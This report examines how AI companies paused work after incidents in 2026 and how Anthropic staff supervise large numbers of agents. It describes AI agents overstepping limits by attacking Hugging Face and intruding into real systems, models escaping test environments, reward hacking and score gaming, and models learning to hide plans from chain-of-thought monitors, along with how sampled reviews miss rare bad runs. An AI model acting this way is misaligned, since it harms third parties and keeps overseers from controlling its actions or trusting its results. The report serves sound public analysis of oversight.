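OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI adds automatic checks and at first gives only a small group of testers access to the most advanced capabilities. Another monitor stops the task when it detects a possible unauthorised action by the model itself. Users of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may then have to review the action before the work continues. Human review did poorly in Anthropic's study of Claude Code.

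### Who noticed the incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of these agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside organisation's environment. The earliest was in April, according to Anadolu Agency. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's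 tests.

OpenAI also learned in August of an intrusion into an Australian government portal in June, and told the government on 10 September.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Delay | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, 4 days before OpenAI traced it |
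| Intrusion into the Australian portal | June | August | 1 to 3 months | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it |
| Three intrusions by Claude models | From April | July | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic reported them on 30 July |

A company can't pause in response to something it hasn't noticed, so these delays limit what any pause can achieve. In the Hugging Face case, the victim raised the alarm. The Claude incidents came to light because a competitor disclosed a similar problem. The Australian case involved a different kind of delay, in which OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least ten days before telling the government that owned the portal.

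To find out whether a model is dangerous enough to cross a safety threshold, testers have to switch off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse, which leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Claude models in all these incidents were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on isolation alone. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

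OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for High models at release, and during development only for Critical models. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, and it took no part in the attack, so the threshold for safeguards during development was too high to cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it usually only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Such a sample can easily miss a rare event. If a company reviewed one run in twenty, it would miss any particular bad run 95% of the time. If there were three bad runs, it would miss all of them about 86% of the time.

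### What the companies stopped

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the early signs that Astra might be Critical as its two reasons for tighter safeguards in training.

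| Company | What it stopped | What prompted it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | Faults were appearing faster than staff could deal with them | After about a month, in spring |
| OpenAI | Some training of its most advanced models | The Hugging Face attack | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | A large training run for a future version of Astra | The attack and the signs that Astra might be Critical | 28 August |
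| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | The intrusions by Claude models | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | The same intrusions | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A model gained internet access that it should not have had | 1 October, after 11 days |

None of these pauses was a complete halt. After its first two weeks, OpenAI continued with smaller training runs under stricter controls while it held back the large one. Anthropic still had some high-risk environments closed at the end of August because staff had yet to review them by hand.

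Before it restarted its cyber tests, Anthropic added an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked its outside testers to confirm before each series of tests that the environment is closed, to state in every prompt what the model may and may not do, and to monitor each run as it happens. Testers can also make sure that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.

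OpenAI's September pause appears to have begun on 20 September, based on the 11-day length reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to the same day, which would make this OpenAI's fastest response of the year. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its isolated environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

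The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. So the incidents in the table are only a small part of what its review found, although the number of organisations doesn't show how serious each case was. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified this.

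The pauses may have improved some models. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and good behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests.

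### When the reviewers fall behind

Anthropic's spring freeze came before anyone had reported an incident. In February, staff noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and took this as a sign of reward hacking. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the habit had appeared.

By spring Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and there were more faults than staff could fix. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to training only after repairing them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer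 than necessary.

In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other organisations and tamper with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the real incidents, but does not consider them the only cause.

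Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their ordinary work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort strengthened the company's internal systems but overlooked tests run by outside organisations. The incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place in those tests.

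Both companies also rely on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A plan to do something unauthorised may appear there before the model acts. OpenAI has reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring. During its review, Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this, because a model penalised for revealing a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out and carry it out anyway. Anthropic now asks its testers to use monitors that also check the model's actions and network activity, which are less affected when the written reasoning doesn't reveal the model's plans.

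### A threshold that is hard to read

The policies also cover abilities other than hacking. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, because faster research leaves less time to find and correct problems. Anthropic's position shows that the conclusion depends heavily on who interprets the measurement.

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. It was less certain in a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

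In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks Anthropic may plausibly have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that the company appeared to have already crossed it (quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

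More data may not resolve such a disagreement. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's figures in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The index doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the speed-up of research, but it presents the same difficulty because the interval includes values both below and above two. A company that wants to carry on can cite the lower values, while its critics cite the higher ones. A policy could avoid this by requiring the company to act as soon as it can't rule out having crossed the threshold. OpenAI came close to this approach with Astra in August, when it paused some work before its tests were conclusive.

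Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too, which would make the risk worse. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

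### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he does not want to halt training. He argues for slowing down because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet.

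The plan from Anthropic's chief executive starts with evaluators who work inside each company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to having evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

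Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

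Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. As of mid-October, OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators but did not yet have any, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

The arrangement might have shortened some of the delays in the table, since an evaluator who can see incident records doesn't have to wait for the company to publish them. It would not have helped with anything the company had failed to notice, unless the evaluators found it first. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, doubts that they have the capacity to do so. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects some things would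 go unreviewed, because the evaluators would have to read as much as the company's employees do while designing their own tests. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

Independence is another concern, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. His objection doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere, because a company with honest leaders would still have a strong financial reason to find its own safeguards adequate.

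### What the law adds

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks its pledge faces embarrassment but no penalty.

Amodei wants binding rules in the long run. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November he had outlined what a law should contain in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on both how fast companies let AI improve itself and the general pace of development. He still considers a full stop to AI development neither feasible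 nor desirable.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei shows why he doubts that governments will keep up. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Illinois will require audits of AI developers, but not until 2028. Governments also disagree with his aim. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow AI development, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a Cold War tactic.

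### Did the thresholds work?

Astra is the best evidence that safety thresholds influenced a company's decisions. OpenAI detected a dangerous ability in tests before release, published a result that was bad for business, and held back a large training run while it built stronger safeguards. Without a written threshold, its staff would have had to argue from scratch about how much hacking ability was too much, with a valuable product nearly ready. OpenAI also made a sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, acting on a test result before the public had access to the model.

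The case against the thresholds is that they didn't prevent the incidents they were meant to prevent. Agents attacked Hugging Face while the relevant rule did not apply to them, and OpenAI paused only afterwards. Most of the other pauses also followed an intrusion or an escape. The companies themselves decided when to stop and restart, and no outside party had confirmed OpenAI's repairs. Five months before it reported its own incidents, Anthropic had given up its unconditional promise to pause.

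Of the six stops in the table, only the delay to OpenAI's large training run was even partly due to a capability threshold. OpenAI also gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason for that delay, so it is impossible to know whether the threshold alone would have caused it. The pauses show that both companies will stop some work after something goes wrong, but that is not what they promised in their policies. Anthropic's spring freeze and its discarded training show that staff can also act on early warnings. People made those decisions when they noticed something odd or could not keep up with their work, and no threshold required them.

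The stops were also minor compared with what a threshold might one day require. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. No company has yet waited nearly that long, or held a model back while a rival released an equivalent one.

Responding to incidents after they happened was tolerable in 2026 because the harm was small. Amodei says the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Companies could find the weakness, fix it and start again. Thresholds exist for abilities whose first misuse might do far more damage, so a company that waits for an incident before pausing would pause too late.

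## Anthropic's workforce: people supervising agents that work more hours than they do

In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments because staff could not keep up with the faults. The rest of the company was under similar pressure at the time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a workforce whose agents work far more hours than the people who direct them. It draws on employment records, usage data, staff surveys, calendars and 17 interviews.

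Two of the report's four authors are economists at Anthropic, one is a professor at MIT and one works at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Anthropic sells these agents and was preparing to sell its shares when it published the report, so it benefits if readers conclude that agents are transforming work. One company's account of itself is weak evidence about other workplaces, and the authors caution that much of what Anthropic does would not carry over to the wider economy. Most of the figures concern hours, output and hiring, which show how much there is to supervise but little about how well people supervise it.

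### Six agent hours for every staff hour

The report counts both interactive agents, which employees instruct and answer during a session, and autonomous agents, which run without anyone directing them. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the report, the two kinds together first worked more hours than staff in March 2026. By August, interactive agents alone were working six times as many hours as staff, so the ratio for all agents was higher. In the research departments, that ratio was 19 to one, as Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work at six to one, and about three minutes at 19 to one.

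Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents write in a week. They converted the output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*).

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
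| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Sales | 35 | 88% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Press accounts of these figures differ. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) puts the reading time for non-technical staff at more than half a working day each week. The original report puts it at half the working week, about five times as long as half a day.

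At 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through 9% of them, so reading everything isn't possible. Much of this output probably doesn't need reading, such as the steps of a search that led nowhere. But nobody can check a contract or a program that fast, so the estimates are a poor guide to how long proper supervision would take.

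### Agents that wait

In interactive sessions, agents spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person to give instructions, confirm a result or choose the next step. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the figure as a share of delays, but other accounts agree that it is a share of session time. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck.

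Hochstein points out that they do not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Waiting can even be a good sign for supervision, because an agent that stops until someone answers is still under that person's control. It may also just mean that the user has gone home. A company that treats all waiting as waste may remove the pauses in which people think, along with the useless ones.

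When several agents are waiting, the employee has to decide which to answer first, with little help from the agents. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Hochstein connects this with a paper from more than twenty years ago, in which Gary Klein and colleagues argued that automation needs a picture of what people are doing and intend to do to work well with them. An agent without that picture can't tell whether its question should wait. Developers could rank requests by what would happen if nobody answered, but they would have to test the ranking, since a bad one could bury the most important request.

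Anthropic's staff have responded by building ways to manage the agents, which the report calls meta-work. They write standing instructions, build dashboards and have one agent review another's output. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and performance reviews for agents. Meta-work grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. These figures cover only sessions with Claude, so they exclude time people spend planning or discussing how to manage their agents. In an April staff survey, 20% said their work had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae.

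People are therefore using Claude to build tools for supervising Claude. This saves a lot of time, but a reviewing agent may overlook the same errors as the agent it reviews, and a dashboard shows only what its builder thought to measure. Unless someone tests the tools with known errors, a dashboard that shows no problems could mean either that there are none or that it can't detect them.

The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage people spent 16% more. Part of the increase reflects the company's growth. Wilmers and colleagues also suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which requires discussion. Deciding what the agents should do is part of supervising them, but it leaves less time to review their work.

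Employees who are not programmers now also supervise agents that write code. Between August 2025 and May 2026, non-technical staff's coding sessions with agents increased 45-fold. According to Financial Express, one sales representative took three to four hours to build a dashboard and a sales-tracking system. A sales representative might well notice if such a dashboard miscounted sales, because sales staff know roughly what the figures should be. They would be much less likely to notice if it let the wrong colleagues see customers' details.

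### More code at the same measured quality

Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose 5.1-fold. Wilmers and colleagues followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not during that period, and found that output rose sharply after adoption. They did not assign the engineers at random, so those who adopted agents may already have been more productive or had larger projects.

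To see whether quality suffered, the researchers compared code written by agents with code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and directory. They found no significant difference in how much of each was deleted or reverted within 90 days. Matching the employee and directory makes this a careful comparison, but it could miss a drop in quality that affected both kinds of code. That could happen if the same colleagues reviewed both and had become less careful with everything.

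The measure also works only for code. Legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts per person, so a lawyer who used to spend an hour on each would now have about 19 minutes. A badly drafted clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later, so counting deletions after 90 days would miss it.

A study of 802 developers at another company (He and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar pattern. The number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, while the share that reviewers merged and the share that developers later reverted both stayed flat. This is some evidence that reviewers with twice as much to read did not simply approve everything, which would probably have raised the merge rate.

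However, both rates could also stay flat if the code and the reviewing each got a little worse. In the invented example below, reviewers reject only faulty pull requests:

| For every 100 pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 12 |
| Faulty, and rejected in review | 8 | 8 |
| Faulty, but merged | 2 | 4 |
| Noticed later and reverted | 1 | 1 |
| Never noticed | 1 | 3 |

In both periods, reviewers merge 92 of every 100 pull requests and developers revert one. But the share of faults that reviewers catch has fallen from 80% to 67%, and the number they miss per 100 pull requests has tripled. Because there are also 2.09 times as many pull requests, the total number of missed faults has risen more than sixfold.

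The example is deliberately unfavourable, and a large decline in quality would probably have shown up in reverts. But developers can revert only the faults they notice, and people who are short of time notice fewer. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change, which doesn't count as a revert. Even if the rate of faults per pull request is constant, doubling the number of pull requests doubles the number of faults people have to find.

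### Research that Claude leads

Research can be harder to check than new code, which a programmer can often test, because a wrong result may still look convincing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, but they supervise a larger part of a project at once and make fewer decisions along the way.

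Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model that consistently rated too high would inflate the share in every month but could still show the trend correctly. If the model rated more or less strictly as the work changed, even the trend would be unreliable. People could check this by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's verdict. The index measures only how much work people have handed over, so a rise to 26% could mean that Claude has become more trustworthy, that staff have become busier, or both.

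In April and August 2026, Anthropic reported experiments with automated alignment researchers, in which Claude agents did alignment research and received a score for how well they did. The agents sometimes tried to game the score, so people still had to check how they had obtained their results. For example, an agent scored on how many test questions a small model answers correctly might find the answers and pass them on, instead of finding a better way to train the model.

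A score makes supervision quicker because nobody has to read every experiment, but it becomes less reliable as agents get better at raising it without doing the intended work. The supervisor then has to work out how an agent could cheat, look for signs of it, and repeat the test in a way that rules it out. Experienced researchers check their own results this way, a skill they usually learn from their failures. If agents run most of the experiments, it is unclear who will get that experience.

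### Fewer junior hires

Since early 2025, juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. The company tripled in size within a year and was still increasing its technical hiring, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer junior hires. If technical hiring had also tripled, the number of juniors hired would be unchanged.

In the April survey, around a third of those who manage machine-learning staff and a fifth of those who manage software engineers said they were hiring less because of AI. Advertisements for junior positions had also fallen sharply since December 2025, shortly before teams that relied heavily on Claude began to say that it could write routine code and find bugs. However, a growing company might also hire more experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI.

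Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an interviewer that the company now hires more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run experiments, and Claude can now do much of that work. Each company has a good reason to hire this way, but the members of those teams were learning to become experienced researchers. Hochstein observes that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually have no senior ones.

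Anthropic can postpone this problem by recruiting people whom other companies have trained. That stops working if other companies do the same. The shortage would appear only years later, when today's senior staff leave and the people who should have replaced them never got a first job. Hiring more juniors at that point would not help for several more years. Gan and Gan's example of late retraining shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

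Anthropic is also building a system to identify jobs that AI is likely to disrupt, so that it can move the people in those jobs elsewhere in the company. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted in People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*, that this doesn't help people Anthropic never hired. They call for government support for retraining and incomes.

Juniors who do get a job may also learn less from their colleagues. For an earlier study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. According to Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic*, one engineer said that junior colleagues came with questions less often because people now tend to ask the AI first. Claude may well give better answers, but a senior engineer who hears the question also finds out what the junior has misunderstood and can mention something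 the junior did not know to ask about.

### Judgement and expertise

When assessing technical candidates, Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on expertise in a particular field. One manager expected models to remain better in some fields than in others and wanted people who could move between fields. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were also 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

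This is hard to reconcile with what Peter McCrory, one of the report's authors, said in January. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), he said that Claude can summarize research in minutes, but that whether the summary has any value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. He added that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight more valuable for them. Someone with excellent judgement who has just moved from marketing to finance may not notice that an agent has recorded next year's income as this year's.

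Hiring managers may mention expertise less only because they expect experienced candidates to have it. General judgement may also be enough where faults soon become obvious, for example when a test fails or a customer complains. Where nothing else would reveal a fault, the overseer has to know the subject, and a company that rewards people for moving between fields may have too few overseers who do.

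### Which parts of the job people can learn

As agents take over the tasks, the people who supervise them are left to set goals, write standards for the work, choose which results to check, and investigate what went wrong. Some of this work is much easier to teach than the rest.

Choosing a sample is the easiest, because the mathematics is simple. Suppose that one in a hundred of an agent's results is faulty. Someone who checks *n* results at random will find at least one fault with probability

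1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If one in a hundred of an agent's results is faulty, a supervisor must check 299 at random to have a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. If one in a thousand is faulty, the supervisor must check 2,995. An employee can learn this in an afternoon, along with when to use random samples. They work well for common faults, but rare and serious faults require a deliberate search where they would do the most harm.

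The formula assumes that the person recognises every fault they see. Someone who recognises only half would need to check 598 results instead of 299, and someone who can't recognise that type of fault would never find it. Training in sampling therefore helps overseers who know the subject but gives others false confidence.

Learning to write standards takes longer. In spring 2026, a team at Anthropic that used to write the greetings in its chatbot built a system to guide agents in writing such text, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for the models. Its members could describe good writing because they had done a lot of it. People can improve a standard by giving it to an agent and looking for results that satisfy its wording but are useless, though they still need to know the work well enough to recognize those results.

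Shen and Tamkin's debugging results suggest that people learn to investigate failures by doing it. An employer could keep a collection of real failures, remove the explanations and have new staff work out what happened. It could then compare their answers with the known causes, so progress would be easy to measure, as it is in few other parts of supervision.

Setting goals is probably the hardest skill to teach. People may not find out that a goal was wrong until months later, when the product fails or the research leads nowhere, so they get few chances to learn from their mistakes. Anthropic's staff say strategy has grown from a fifth of their job to 90% of it, according to Inc. Russia. They had usually spent years doing the rest of the job first, and nobody yet knows whether people can learn to set good goals without that experience.

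These differences suggest a way to keep hiring juniors. Instead of writing routine code, they could investigate a sample of the agents' failures, repair some of them by hand and explain the causes to a senior colleague. They would see far more failures in a year than an engineer who writes code alone, and the company would learn what its agents get wrong. But the senior colleague would need time to listen, and Anthropic says it is short of attention. The company would also have to pay for years of training, and the employee might then leave for a competitor.
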